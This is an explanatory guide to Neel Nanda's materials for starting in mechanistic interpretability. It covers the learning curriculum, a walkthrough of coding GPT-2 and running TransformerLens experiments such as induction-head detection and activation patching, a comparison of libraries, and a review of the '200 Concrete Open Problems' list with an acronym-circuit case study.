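# Neel Nanda's guides to starting in mechanistic interpretability and choosing first projects

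## What the guides are and what a beginner should learn first

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network works by examining its internals. A network's behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts. An engineer can learn almost nothing from reading through the weights about why the network gives one answer rather than another. Researchers in this field study the weights and the intermediate numbers the network computes, and try to work out how it reaches its answer. Most of the work relevant to beginners is on language models, which predict the next piece of a text. The usual practice model is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and is tiny by current standards.

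Neel Nanda runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to a 2025 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Before that, Nanda studied at Cambridge, worked at Anthropic with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, and then worked independently, partly to produce teaching materials for the field (Filan, 2023).

### The vocabulary

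GPT-2 and nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which are networks that alternate two kinds of layer. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An activation is a number or vector that the model computes while processing an input, so activations change from one prompt to the next while the weights stay the same.

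The most important activation is the residual stream, a vector at each token position (768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2) that every layer reads from and adds to. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. An MLP layer processes each position separately. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, and the term also refers to such a network used on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities.

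A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable task. In the standard example, GPT-2 is given an unfinished sentence in which John and Mary go to the shops and John then gives a bottle of milk to somebody. GPT-2 completes it with "Mary" rather than "John", and researchers have traced this to a particular group of attention heads. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda lists that group among the well-understood circuits but concedes that the term "circuit" is "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined".

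The meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" has also shifted. Nanda's glossary defines it as reverse engineering human-readable algorithms from a model's learned weights, as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. By September 2025, Nanda preferred a looser definition, any approach to understanding a model that uses its internals, and had decided that complete reverse engineering was the wrong target. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, described the same change for the whole DeepMind team. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The older teaching material is still fine for vocabulary, but reverse engineering, the goal behind it, is no longer either team's first priority.

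### The guides in order

The oldest guide is a deliberately barebones list of prerequisites by Nanda and Jess Smith. They wrote it because people "wildly overestimate" the skills they need before they can start. It now opens with a note that its successor is a better place to begin.

That successor is "Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability", from December 2022. Nanda meant it to give newcomers a working understanding of the transformer, enough familiarity with the tools to run quick experiments, and a rough overview of the literature. "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", from the same month, offered research questions for people who had learned these basics.

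Nanda then wrote a compressed version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, for a weekend hackathon run by Apart Research. It cuts the preparation down to watching one introductory video and skimming a code demonstration. Participants then pick a problem and go back to the teaching material only when stuck. Nanda admits that a weekend is too short to learn the prerequisites properly, and counts a weekend spent only on learning as a success.

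The 2025 posts on the research process cover what comes after the basics. The first, *How I Think About My Research Process*, appeared on 26 April 2025. Nanda credits the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro as co-author, having given it a long voice memo and 200,000 tokens of old blog posts. To demystify research, the post breaks it into stages and gives advice on the typical mistakes in each.

"How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher" is Nanda's rewritten guide, dated 2 September 2025. It divides the path into three stages. The first covers the basics, and the other two consist of research projects of increasing length. In December 2025 he added a note linking to the newer posts on pragmatic interpretability. No 2026 edition seems to have replaced the guide, though some of its details are out of date.

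### The 2022 steps

Nanda and Smith start with mathematics, mostly linear algebra. They want the learner to understand what a basis is and how to change one, that a matrix is a linear map, and that a vector space is a geometric object with no naturally correct set of coordinates.

That last item has a direct use. Many researchers work on the hypothesis that a model represents a property of the text ("this is Python code", say) as a direction in the space of activations. A layer that uses the property projects the residual stream onto that direction and discards everything at right angles to it. The 768 individual coordinates have little or no meaning of their own, so a learner who pictures the vector as 768 labelled slots will look for meaning in single coordinates instead of directions.

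The rest of the list is modest: basic probability, enough calculus to see that training relies on the chain rule, Python, about a third of a set of 100 exercises in the numerical library NumPy, and the ability to fit a linear regression in PyTorch, the Python library most researchers use to build networks. The only technique Nanda insists on is using einops and einsum, two notations for rearranging and multiplying arrays, because the ordinary methods lead to bugs that raise no error.

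In "Concrete Steps", Nanda divides the path into four steps, each with a test of whether the learner is ready to move on. The right-hand column shows the estimates Nanda gave when a reader asked how long the steps take.

| Step | Success criterion | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| General machine learning | Write an MLP in PyTorch and train it on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits | 10–40 hours |
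| Transformers, understood deeply | Write a working GPT-2 in a template notebook, with no copying and pasting | 10–20 hours |
| Tools and basic techniques | Work through the tutorials for TransformerLens, Nanda's library for reading and changing a model's activations, and understand 80% of the solutions | 10–20 hours |
| Key concepts (optional) | Read the glossary through, and have a rough idea of what 80% of its sections are about | 5–20 hours |

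The time estimates total 35 to 100 hours. Nanda was "extremely uncertain" about them and left them out of the guide because he thought someone who needed 60 hours for a step labelled 20 would feel bad for no reason.

Nanda deliberately made the criteria uneven in difficulty. Training an MLP on MNIST is a first-week exercise in most machine learning courses, and he set the bar that low to keep people from getting sidetracked by the rest of the subject. The transformer step is more demanding. Engineers in ordinary machine learning can often treat the model as a black box, but interpretability researchers study its internals, so a learner needs to know every part of the transformer.

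Nanda wanted beginners to spend at least a third of their time, across all the steps, writing code and playing with model internals. He thought that engaging seriously with a paper also meant loading the model it studied and testing the basic claims.

### The first month in the 2025 guide

The 2025 version limits stage one to a month, by which Nanda means a full working month of about 200 hours, so part-time learners can take longer and people with a head start should move on sooner. This is twice the top of the 2022 estimate, but learners now also have to rent a cloud GPU (the kind of processor that runs these models), call commercial language models from code, and get a sense of a much larger literature. The month also starts from a more advanced point than the 2022 estimate did, because Nanda assumes basic Python and introductory machine learning. A complete novice has to get through something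 like the old prerequisites list first.

Linear algebra again comes first, and Nanda calls it by far the most valuable mathematics to learn. Beyond some probability, information theory, optimisation and vector calculus, the advice is not to bother with other areas except for fun. The learner then codes a simple transformer from scratch and picks up four techniques that Nanda marks as essential:

- activation patching, which means copying an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another, to see whether it causes the difference in output;
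- linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to test whether they carry some piece of information;
- sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few (ideally interpretable) components. The learner has to be able to use one, not train one;
- maximum activating dataset examples, the texts on which a given part of the model responds most strongly.

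The standard is to be able to code each one on GPT-2 Small, with as much help from documentation and language models as needed, and to explain its core correctly to a friend. Steering vectors (vectors added to a model's activations to shift its behaviour) and direct logit attribution (splitting a logit into the contributions of separate components) are only nice to have.

For most of the coding, Nanda sends people to ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a free online course by Callum McDougall, who also wrote the tutorials in the 2022 steps. The course is also the syllabus of an in-person bootcamp of four to five weeks. It is far too big to finish in a month, so Nanda selects parts of it. He considers set 1.1, on building a transformer, and the first three sections of set 1.2, on tools and basic methods, essential. He also recommends set 1.4.1, on patching, and suggests skimming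 a set on sparse autoencoders.

One of these numbers has since changed. Nanda lists the sparse autoencoder set as 1.3.2. *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026) includes a chapter list compiled in August, where sparse autoencoders are at 1.3.3 and 1.3.2 is a set on function vectors and model steering. Set 1.4.1 has kept its number. ARENA also now has a set on linear probes, 1.3.1, an essential technique for which Nanda had no ARENA exercise to recommend in 2025.

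Kaieda, a self-taught learner partway through the course, had trouble keeping track of array shapes and what each dimension stands for after an einops or einsum operation, but rarely got stuck on the mathematics. This is one learner's experience, but it fits with Nanda and Smith's insistence on those two notations. It suggests that anyone who finds set 1.1 slow going should practise array manipulation before turning to another linear algebra textbook.

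Nanda puts less emphasis on reading. He advises beginners to skim widely, using a language model to summarise papers and answer questions, and to read at least one paper carefully and in full. Reading in full means writing a summary and being able to explain why the paper exists and what problem its authors wanted to solve.

Nanda also recommends using language models as tutors throughout, but advises against using coding assistants or pasting in generated code for the exercises, because the point is to learn rather than to finish. Practice has since become less strict. For Kaieda, doing the exercises alongside the coding agent Claude Code worked best, and McDougall now leans towards letting learners use such tools to go faster and complete only the exercises that seem worth the time. Nanda expected this part of the guide to become outdated quickly, and the models it names are now more than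 a year old.

### Why stop after a month

Beginners, especially academics, often spend months reading papers before writing any code, which feels diligent. Nanda thinks this works badly in mechanistic interpretability because experiments are so quick to run. Someone with the basics can run a simple experiment on a small model in minutes, where ordinary machine learning might take hours or days, and models up to the size of GPT-2 Medium (about 300 million parameters) fit in a free online notebook. A learner who spends three more weeks reading therefore misses many small experiments, each of which would have corrected some misunderstanding immediately.

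Starting a project also helps a beginner work out what to study. The literature is large, most of it will be irrelevant to any given person, and a beginner has no good way to tell which parts matter before starting a project. If the project depends on a probe, the learner has a reason to find out how probes mislead, and will remember the answer. Nanda therefore warns learners not to expect to feel finished at the end of the month, since the plan includes going back to fill gaps.

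The 200-hour figure deserves less weight than the argument for it. Nanda gives no data for the number, which looks like a rule of thumb from supervising many beginners and seeing more of them start too late than too early. He intends the curriculum as preparation for independent research. This preparation is often enough for an academic lab, but he says most industry labs demand much stronger engineering skills, which take far longer to acquire.

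### Relying on one author

"Concrete Steps" opens with an apology for linking mostly to resources that Nanda made. The reason given in 2022 was that hardly anyone else was making any. Nanda apologised again in 2025, but this time gave the reason as "that's what I know best". The change makes sense, since by then, on Wiblin's account, the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years.

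This matters less for linear algebra and the structure of GPT-2, which would be the same whoever taught them, or for coding a transformer, which works if it passes the notebook's tests. But a beginner who follows the 2022 path exactly learns the field's terms from Nanda's glossary, its tools from Nanda's library and its important papers from Nanda's annotated list, and will have trouble telling consensus from one researcher's opinion. Nanda's own change of mind about reverse engineering shows how much that difference can matter.

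The 2025 guide is better in this respect. Nanda offers a second library, nnsight, as an alternative to TransformerLens, and recommends a review of open problems by many leading researchers, warning that they are opinionated and disagree with one another. Comparing the guide with somebody else's course syllabus is another easy check. The reading list in the syllabus from David Bau's lab at Northeastern University introduces the logit lens (decoding a model's intermediate activations as if they were its final ones) through the 2020 blog post that proposed it and later papers that refined and applied it.

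## Writing GPT-2 from scratch and running first experiments

In both the 2022 and 2025 guides, the learner codes GPT-2 before trying to interpret it. Nanda recorded an hour-long video on what a transformer is and a 90-minute video on implementing GPT-2. The second video comes with a template notebook that has built-in tests, and Nanda allows two to eight hours to complete it. ARENA has its own version of the exercise, and the TransformerLens project page lists Nanda's two videos beside ARENA's version.

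The learner writes the code for GPT-2's calculation and uses the weights OpenAI has published, so the exercise involves no training. Because those weights are fixed, every intermediate number has one right value, which the learner can check against an existing implementation.

### The parts of the model

GPT-2 Small is a stack of 12 blocks, each an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. The blog walkthrough *Building GPT-2 From Scratch* implements it in Nanda's style and uses his code as the reference, so it is a convenient guide to the formulas.

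The input is a list of token numbers. The token embedding is a table, W_E, with a row of 768 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens, and the code looks up the row for each token. Attention is mostly blind to word order, so GPT-2 has a second table, W_pos, with a row for each of 1,024 positions. The sum of the two rows is the starting value of the residual stream:

`r = W_E[token] + W_pos[position]`

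For a batch of texts, r has the shape [batch, position, 768] and keeps it through all 12 blocks. The position embedding table has 1,024 rows, one per position, so the model can take at most 1,024 tokens per text.

Each layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream. LayerNorm, the normalising step, works on each position separately. It subtracts the mean μ of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β, each 768 numbers long:

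`LN(x) = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β`

The constant ε is 0.00001 and prevents division by zero.

Attention is the hardest part to write. Each of the 12 heads turns the 768 numbers at every position into three vectors of 64 numbers, a query, a key and a value:

`Q = x W_Q + b_Q,  K = x W_K + b_K,  V = x W_V + b_V`

Each of these weight matrices has the shape [12, 768, 64], and Q, K and V each have the shape [batch, position, 12, 64]. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is a score for how much the first should attend to the second. Dot products of 64-number vectors tend to be large, so the code divides them by √64, which is 8. It then applies the causal mask, which replaces every score for a later token with a huge negative number. Softmax, the formula that also turns logits into probabilities, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

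`A = softmax(mask(Q Kᵀ / √64))`

This attention pattern has the shape [batch, 12, position, position]. Each head uses its pattern to take a weighted average of the values, and W_O, of shape [12, 64, 768], converts the result back to the width of the residual stream. The layer's output is the sum over heads:

`Attn(x) = Σ (A V) W_O + b_O`

OpenAI's code keeps the query, key and value weights in one matrix. Nanda separates them and gives each head its own index, so a researcher can read or delete one head without working out which columns belong to it.

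The MLP layer widens each position's vector to 3,072 numbers and narrows it again:

`MLP(x) = GELU(x W_in + b_in) W_out + b_out`

GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. Without it, W_in and W_out would be equivalent to a single matrix. W_in has shape [768, 3,072] and W_out has shape [3,072, 768].

A block adds the output of each layer to the residual stream and never overwrites it:

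`r ← r + Attn(LN(r)),  then  r ← r + MLP(LN(r))`

After the twelfth block comes a last LayerNorm and then the unembedding, a matrix W_U of shape [768, 50,257] that produces the logits:

`logits = LN(r) W_U`

### Counting the parameters

Adding up the shapes is a quick way to check that nothing is missing.

| Part | Working | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
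| Positional embedding | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Attention, one block | 4 × (12 × 768 × 64) + 4 × 768 biases | 2,362,368 |
| MLP, one block | 2 × (768 × 3,072) + 3,072 + 768 biases | 4,722,432 |
| Two LayerNorms, one block | 2 × (768 + 768) | 3,072 |
| All 12 blocks | 12 × 7,087,872 | 85,054,464 |
| Final LayerNorm | 768 + 768 | 1,536 |
| **Total** | | **124,439,808** |

The total doesn't include separate parameters for the unembedding because the original GPT-2 reuses the token embedding there, transposed. Nanda's implementation stores a second copy, so a learner who counts the same model's parameters in PyTorch will get about 163 million. His documentation lists GPT-2 Small at 85 million, which covers only the 12 blocks.

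### Checking the result

*Building GPT-2 From Scratch* tests individual parts of the model in two ways. The first test feeds random numbers into a part and prints the output's shape. The second copies in the reference model's weights, gives both versions the same input and counts how many output values agree within a small tolerance. For the blog's LayerNorm, embeddings and attention layer, 100% of the values matched.

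Comparing values matters more than comparing shapes, because the usual mistakes in attention leave the shapes intact. If a learner forgets the causal mask, every token can attend to later tokens. The last token's output is still right because no tokens follow it, so about 11% of the values would match on the blog's nine-token test prompt. Leaving out the division by 8 makes the scores eight times too large, and most of the attention goes to a single token. Applying softmax along the query dimension instead of the key dimension raises no error either, because both dimensions have one entry per token.

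The walkthrough also has two checks that don't test what they should. The cell under the MLP code tests the attention layer a second time, so the walkthrough never compares the MLP with the reference. The MLP does differ slightly, since it uses the exact GELU function, whereas OpenAI used an approximation that differs from it by less than 0.001. The problem with the final check is worse. The new model writes 100 tokens, and the reference model then continues from that text instead of starting again from the original prompt, so the two printouts would begin identically however bad the new model was.

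A better final test gives both models the same tokens and compares all the logits. Checking that every weight has loaded also helps, because the blog uses a PyTorch setting that skips any parameter whose name doesn't match. A misspelt name therefore leaves random numbers in the model without an error message.

### What TransformerLens adds

A handwritten GPT-2 is awkward to experiment on because the code discards most intermediate values as soon as it has used them. Nanda had a similar problem after leaving Anthropic, where researchers inspected models with an internal tool called Garcon. There was plenty of free software for training and running models but very little for studying their internals, so he wrote TransformerLens, modelling its main features on Garcon. Older notebooks, including the blog walkthrough, use the library's former name, EasyTransformer.

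In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda introduces the basic operations on GPT-2 Small. One line of code loads the model, and another, `run_with_cache`, runs it on a text and saves every activation, which the learner can then look up by name and layer. For a 33-token sentence, the attention patterns of one layer are an array of shape [12, 33, 33], with one 33×33 grid for each of the 12 heads.

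A hook is a function attached to a named point in the model. When the calculation reaches that point, the library passes the activation to the function and replaces it with whatever the function returns. If the function returns nothing and doesn't change the activation, the model runs as normal, so a hook can also just read activations. PyTorch's own hooks attach to whole layers, which makes values inside a layer, such as the attention pattern, harder to reach.

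Nanda's first example is an ablation, which means deleting a component and measuring how much worse the model performs. The hook sets the values of one attention head in the first layer to zero. The model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) rises from 3.999 to 5.453 on the test sentence. On average, the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about four. The accompanying text calls this head 7, but the code deletes head 8.

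The library normally removes hooks at the end of a run, but if the run crashes halfway, a hook can stay attached and silently alter the next experiment. Calling `reset_hooks()` clears them, and Nanda recommends trying it whenever strange bugs appear.

### Finding induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence by attending to the token that followed the current token last time. If "Michael Jordan" has already appeared in an article and the model reaches "Michael" again, the head attends to "Jordan" and raises the logit for that token. The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that stores, at each position, which token came before.

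Ordinary text is a poor test of whether the model copies from earlier text, since it may have learned in training that "Jordan" often follows "Michael". Nanda therefore generates 50 random tokens and repeats them, so that the only way to predict the second half is to copy from the first. He makes ten such sequences and plots the average loss at each position. The loss is very high throughout the first half and drops sharply once the repetition begins.

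The next step is to find the heads responsible. In the second half, the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence is always 49 places back (50 − 1). A hook on every attention pattern measures how much attention each head gives the token at that distance, averaged over the text. A head that spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens would score about 0.014. Head 5 in layer 5 (counting from zero) scores extremely high, and its attention pattern shows a clear diagonal stripe 49 places back.

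This is a good first experiment because the learner can predict the answer before running it, and because it is easy to repeat on other models. Nanda reruns it on DistilGPT-2, a version with half as many layers, by changing little more than the model's name. However, the score only measures where a head attends. To show that the head causes the correct prediction, the learner has to intervene, for example by deleting the head and checking whether the loss in the second half goes up.

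### Activation patching

Patching is a more precise intervention than deletion. Nanda's example uses two versions of the unfinished sentence about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. They differ only in the giver's name, which is Mary in the clean prompt and John in the corrupted one.

The correct next word for the clean prompt is "John". Nanda measures performance as the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary" at the last position. This logit difference is 4.276 on the clean prompt, where the model gives "John" about 72 times the probability of "Mary", and −2.738 on the corrupted prompt, where it gives "Mary" about 15 times the probability of "John".

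The experiment caches the activations from the clean run and then runs the model on the corrupted prompt, with a hook that replaces the residual stream at one layer and one position with the clean version. It repeats this for each of the 12 layers and every position, and scores each run on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the patch has fully restored the clean behaviour:

`score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)`

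If a patch raises the logit difference to 2.0, its score is (2.0 + 2.738) / (4.276 + 2.738) = 4.738 / 7.014, or about 0.68. A score of 0.39 corresponds to a logit difference of zero, where the model gives both names the same probability.

The learner can test the code against patching scores that are known in advance. At the start of the first layer, the prompts differ only at the giver's name, so patching there turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one and must score 1. Patching any other position at that point must score 0. In Nanda's results, the giver's name remains the only position that matters until heads in layers 7 and 8 move the information to the final token, where the model uses it to predict the recipient's name.

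GPT-2 is also biased towards "John" over "Mary" by about 1.3 logits, a factor of 3.7 in probability, whatever the prompt. The subtractions in the score cancel this bias, but it distorts the raw logit differences. A learner who uses more than this one pair of prompts should include pairs with the names swapped, so that the bias averages out.

### A learner's first ablations

It is easy to read too much into experiments like these. *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability*, a project for an AI safety course by the training organisation BlueDot, draws on Nanda's material and is an example of this. Its author trained a one-layer transformer, with a residual stream only four numbers wide, to reverse a list of eight digits from 0 to 3 and add 1 to each (with 3 wrapping round to 0). The model made no mistakes on 5,536 lists held back from training. The attention pattern ran mostly along the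 expected diagonal, and the author concluded that attention does the reversing and the MLP does the adding.

Accuracy falls to 17.67% without the MLP's output and 29.19% without the attention layer's, where random guessing would give 25%. (The author describes the attention ablation as more damaging, but removing the MLP's output lowers accuracy more.) These results seem consistent with the write-up's claim about what each layer does, but they show only that the model needs both. The author also printed the model's best guess before and after the MLP at four positions. At two of them the guess was already correct before the MLP, so the layers' roles can't be as separate as the write-up claims. An attention layer can add 1 with its own matrices, because this only relabels four digits.

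### Steering, probes and sparse autoencoders

The 2025 guide includes an exercise that combines most of these skills. The learner calls a commercial language model from code to generate 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs GPT-2 Small on all of them, and records the residual stream at a middle layer. The steering vector is the mean activation on the happy prompts minus the mean on the sad ones:

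`v = mean(happy) − mean(sad)`

A hook then adds a multiple of v to the residual stream while GPT-2 continues unrelated prompts, and a language model rates how happy the results sound. If the vector works, the rating goes up. The learner should try several multiples, since a small one may do nothing and a large one can turn the text into nonsense. The hook should skip the first token, which behaves differently because many attention heads attend to it by default when no other token is relevant. Adding a random vector of the same length is an easy control.

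The same 64 prompts are enough for a first linear probe. The learner trains the probe to tell happy from sad using the 768 activations, then tests it on prompts not used in training. Success shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that GPT-2 uses it. Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the output. Probing and steering both require the researcher to choose the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a long list of unlabeled candidate components, and the researcher must work out what each one represents. The code for sparse autoencoders has moved from TransformerLens to a separate library, SAELens.

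### Choosing a library in late 2026

In September 2025, Nanda recommended TransformerLens for models of up to about 9 billion parameters, especially for complicated experiments or work across many models. For larger models he suggested nnsight, which was faster and wrapped the standard Hugging Face code for running language models. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents nnsight alongside NDIF, a service that runs large models on its own hardware for researchers to study remotely. The hosted models included the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, which needs far more hardware than a beginner could rent.

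Much of this contrast has gone. TransformerLens used to reimplement every model, so adding each new design took a lot of work and could introduce errors. Larson (2026) announced version 3 in *TransformerLens 3.0* on 17 April. This version wraps the Hugging Face code, as nnsight does. It launched with support for 48 model designs and about 9,000 models, while version 2 had started with roughly two dozen model families. Jonah Larson, a software engineer, had taken over from Bryce Meyer as primary maintainer that February.

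The change affects anyone following an older tutorial. `HookedTransformer`, the loading method in Nanda's demo, still works, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version, so new code should use `TransformerBridge`. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the caching and hook commands are unchanged, and the old names for points in the model still work.

The main trap is that the old loading method simplified the weights, for instance by merging LayerNorm's scale and shift into the next layer, while the new one leaves them unchanged. The simplification doesn't change the model's predictions, so the induction and patching experiments should give the same results. It does affect techniques that split a logit into contributions, so learners using those should call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading.

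Larson's announcement listed splitting a model across several GPUs as a missing feature. The current reference page, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, lists options for it, so there is one less reason to avoid the library for large models.

Remote access is still a good reason to choose nnsight. NDIF's *Releases* (2026) lists two versions from January, 0.5.14 and 0.5.15. Version 0.5.14 improved remote execution and compatibility with vLLM, a fast engine for running models. But nnsight keeps each model's own layer names, so code for GPT-2 won't run on Llama unchanged. Dumas wrote an add-on, nnterp, that gives the layers common names across models.

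In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) released a newer alternative, the library that runs Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals. It has 34 standard hook points and uses vLLM by default. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of the ordinary Hugging Face code on one large model. The extra speed could matter a great deal in a later project, but the experiments above run in minutes on GPT-2 with any of these tools, and most of Nanda's teaching material uses TransformerLens.

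## Choosing a first problem: replications and the 200 open problems

"Concrete Steps" offers three ways to continue after the basics: build on a paper, work on a concrete open problem, or read around the field. Nanda suggests looking at all three and following whichever appeals. He also suggests that anyone stuck on one for several weeks try another for a few days.

People with no preference should start with a paper. A paper provides a model, a method and a claimed answer, so beginners whose results look wrong have something to compare them with, while an open problem provides only a question. Nanda calls open problems a less gentle introduction and recommends starting with one only to people who find the idea exciting. Newcomers often feel overwhelmed by the choice of problems or find none of them appealing. Nanda recommends that they start with a paper too, because people find a problem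 more exciting when they can see why it matters and how to make progress on it.

In 2022, Nanda advised that people who chose to read around the field should understand a few papers deeply rather than skim many, and produce something from the ones they liked best, such as a blog post, a talk or a notebook that reproduces the main claims.

### From replication to extension

Learners can test a paper's claims as they read by adapting the TransformerLens demos, which takes little new code. The replication can be rough. They should keep asking why each technique would reveal anything true about the model, where it would fail, and which results look cherry-picked. The claim that seems most suspicious is a good place to start experimenting. If nothing stands out, the default extension is to check whether the results hold in another model.

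The circuit for the John and Mary sentence is an example. The original paper studied GPT-2 Small, so an obvious follow-up is whether similar models solve the task in the same way. Nanda's list of open problems includes this question for a set of models from Stanford, for which a learner can reuse nearly all of the original code. It also includes a harder version for GPT-Neo, a model of the same size that seems to depend more on its MLP layers for this task. Either answer is informative, because a circuit that appears in only one model may be an accident of that model's training.

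When researchers deleted an important head in this circuit, a later head took over its job, so the experiment understated the first head's importance. As another follow-up, Nanda asks whether the earlier heads in the circuit have backups too. A learner can test this by deleting them one at a time and measuring how much the remaining heads compensate.

### The 200 problems

Nanda, in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, sorted the questions into nine categories, each with its own post:

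- toy language models with one to four layers
- circuits in real language models
- small models trained on algorithmic tasks, such as addition
- superposition, where a model represents more features than it has dimensions
- how circuits form during training
- techniques and tools
- image models
- reinforcement learning, where a model learns by acting and receiving rewards
- the features that individual neurons in language models respond to

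The list has more than 200 problems, despite its title. Kunvar's *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, an online table of the whole list, has 339 rows, though some are variations on the same question. The largest category, on neurons, has 63 rows.

Nanda graded every problem by difficulty and starred the ones he personally found exciting. He described the time estimates as very rough guesses.

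| Grade | Nanda's estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A few days to two weeks, after some preparation | Train a small transformer to sort lists of a fixed length, and work out how it does it |
| B | At least several weeks | How does GPT-2 produce three-letter acronyms? |
| C | Possibly a two- to three-month internship project | Language models sometimes know phone numbers. How do they store them? |
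| D | Only a rough idea, which needs a lot of planning first | Do models improve smoothly with size because many tiny, sudden improvements average out? |

Nanda advises beginners to take a problem rated A or B. He expects their sense of what is easy to be wildly wrong at first, so he suggests picking something that looks almost too easy and moving on to a harder problem if it proves too easy. He tells them not to worry about finding the best problem. One approach is to choose five favourites, spend a day or two on each, and continue with the one that went best. This suits problems that need little setup, and Nanda considers problems that need more a bad choice for a first project anyway.

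The other main advice is to use small models, from one-layer models to those with about 2 billion parameters. In 2022 Nanda thought that models of 6 or 7 billion parameters were the largest worth the trouble, and that beginners should be much more cautious about projects that involve training. Better tools have since raised these limits.

### Who worked on what

Two public tables tracked the problems. Jay Bailey made the first, *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, so that people could sort the problems by difficulty, find collaborators and avoid repeating each other's work. Kunvar's table came later and added filters. Both have a column for finished work and another for people who have started a problem or want to.

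About seven months after the list appeared, only 12 of its problems had any recorded work. That was on 20 July 2023, when the play-money prediction market *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* opened.

Bailey's table has filled up somewhat since then, but unevenly. About 10 of the 33 algorithmic problems now link to some work, compared with 6 of the 38 on circuits in real language models and none of the 23 on toy language models. The algorithmic problems are probably popular because they are self-contained. The learner trains the model, knows the correct answer for every input, and can tell when the explanation is complete.

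These counts are a poor measure of how many problems people have solved. The tables depended on volunteers, who had to leave a comment and wait for a maintainer to approve it, so a blank entry means only that nobody reported anything. A filled entry may not mean that the problem was solved. One contributor describes the linked project as a partial solution, and another says only that a paper "may tackle" the problem.

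### Problem 2.4: three-letter acronyms

The acronym problem is an example of a blank entry with a published answer. Nanda's version is to explain how a model continues a phrase such as "the Ringmaster Friendship Union (" with "RFU". Kunvar's table has nothing beside it, and Bailey's has only one person's expression of interest from July 2023. But García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo worked out much of the answer for GPT-2 Small in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024), published at AISTATS, a machine learning conference.

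They began by building 800 prompts. GPT-2 might have memorised well-known acronyms such as CPU, so they combined common nouns at random into phrases like "The Wreck Vibe Zipper". Each noun had to split into exactly two tokens, the first being just the capital letter, which cut the list from 6,775 nouns to 381. GPT-2 handled these phrases well, scoring the correct letter 2.22 logits above the highest-scoring wrong letter on average, which corresponds to a probability about nine times as high.

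They then used activation patching in the opposite direction from Nanda's demo, copying activations from a corrupted prompt into a normal run and looking for a drop in performance. For each letter, they separately corrupted the word it stands for, the earlier words, and the acronym letters already written. Corrupting the word the letter stands for had a large effect, lowering the logit difference by up to 5. They found that the information stays at the word's capital letter until about layer 8, when attention heads move it to the end of the prompt. Patching the MLP layers made little difference.

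Four heads account for most of this behavior. García-Carrasco and colleagues named them letter mover heads because they attend to the capital letter of the next word and copy it. Four other heads pass along weaker information about the previous words. The circuit therefore contains eight of the model's 144 heads.

To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the 800 prompts. When they did this to all 144 heads, the model failed. Restoring a single letter mover, head 11 in layer 8, raised the logit difference for the third letter from about −1 to about 2, and restoring all eight heads returned performance to the full model's level.

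They also asked how the heads find the right word, particularly for the first letter, when there are no earlier letters to use. Swapping the position embeddings of the first and third words hardly changed where the main letter mover attended, but swapping how much those words attended to the first token had a clear effect. That attention generally falls as a token gets further from the start, so the model can use it as a rough measure of position.

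The averages came from prompts that all contained an acronym, so they preserved whatever information the model uses to detect that an acronym is due. The test therefore shows that the eight heads are enough to choose the letters, but not that they are enough to recognise the task.

García-Carrasco and colleagues used TransformerLens and cited it, along with a paper that Nanda co-wrote, but they didn't cite the 200 problems. They said they chose acronyms because earlier circuit work had explained only single-token predictions. They may have read the list or had the same idea independently, so it would be wrong to count the paper as a success for the list.

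### Why Nanda withdrew the list

On 19 July 2024, Nanda added a note to the top of the list saying that it was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. For example, it didn't cover sparse autoencoders, which he then considered one of the more interesting areas in the field. He hoped to write a second version. People kept signing up for problems in Bailey's table until at least May 2025.

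The example was out of date just over a year later, when Nanda named incremental work on sparse autoencoders as one of three fads in his 2025 guide. He uses "fad" for a line of research that is popular for a year or so, makes some progress, then runs into its limits and loses the field's interest. Newcomers catching up on the literature may not notice that the field has lost interest.

The first fad is interpreting toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, including Nanda's own work on modular addition. He thinks these projects have shown that such models are sometimes interpretable, and doubts that more detailed findings will carry over to real language models. This rules out the category of problems on the list that people had taken up most.

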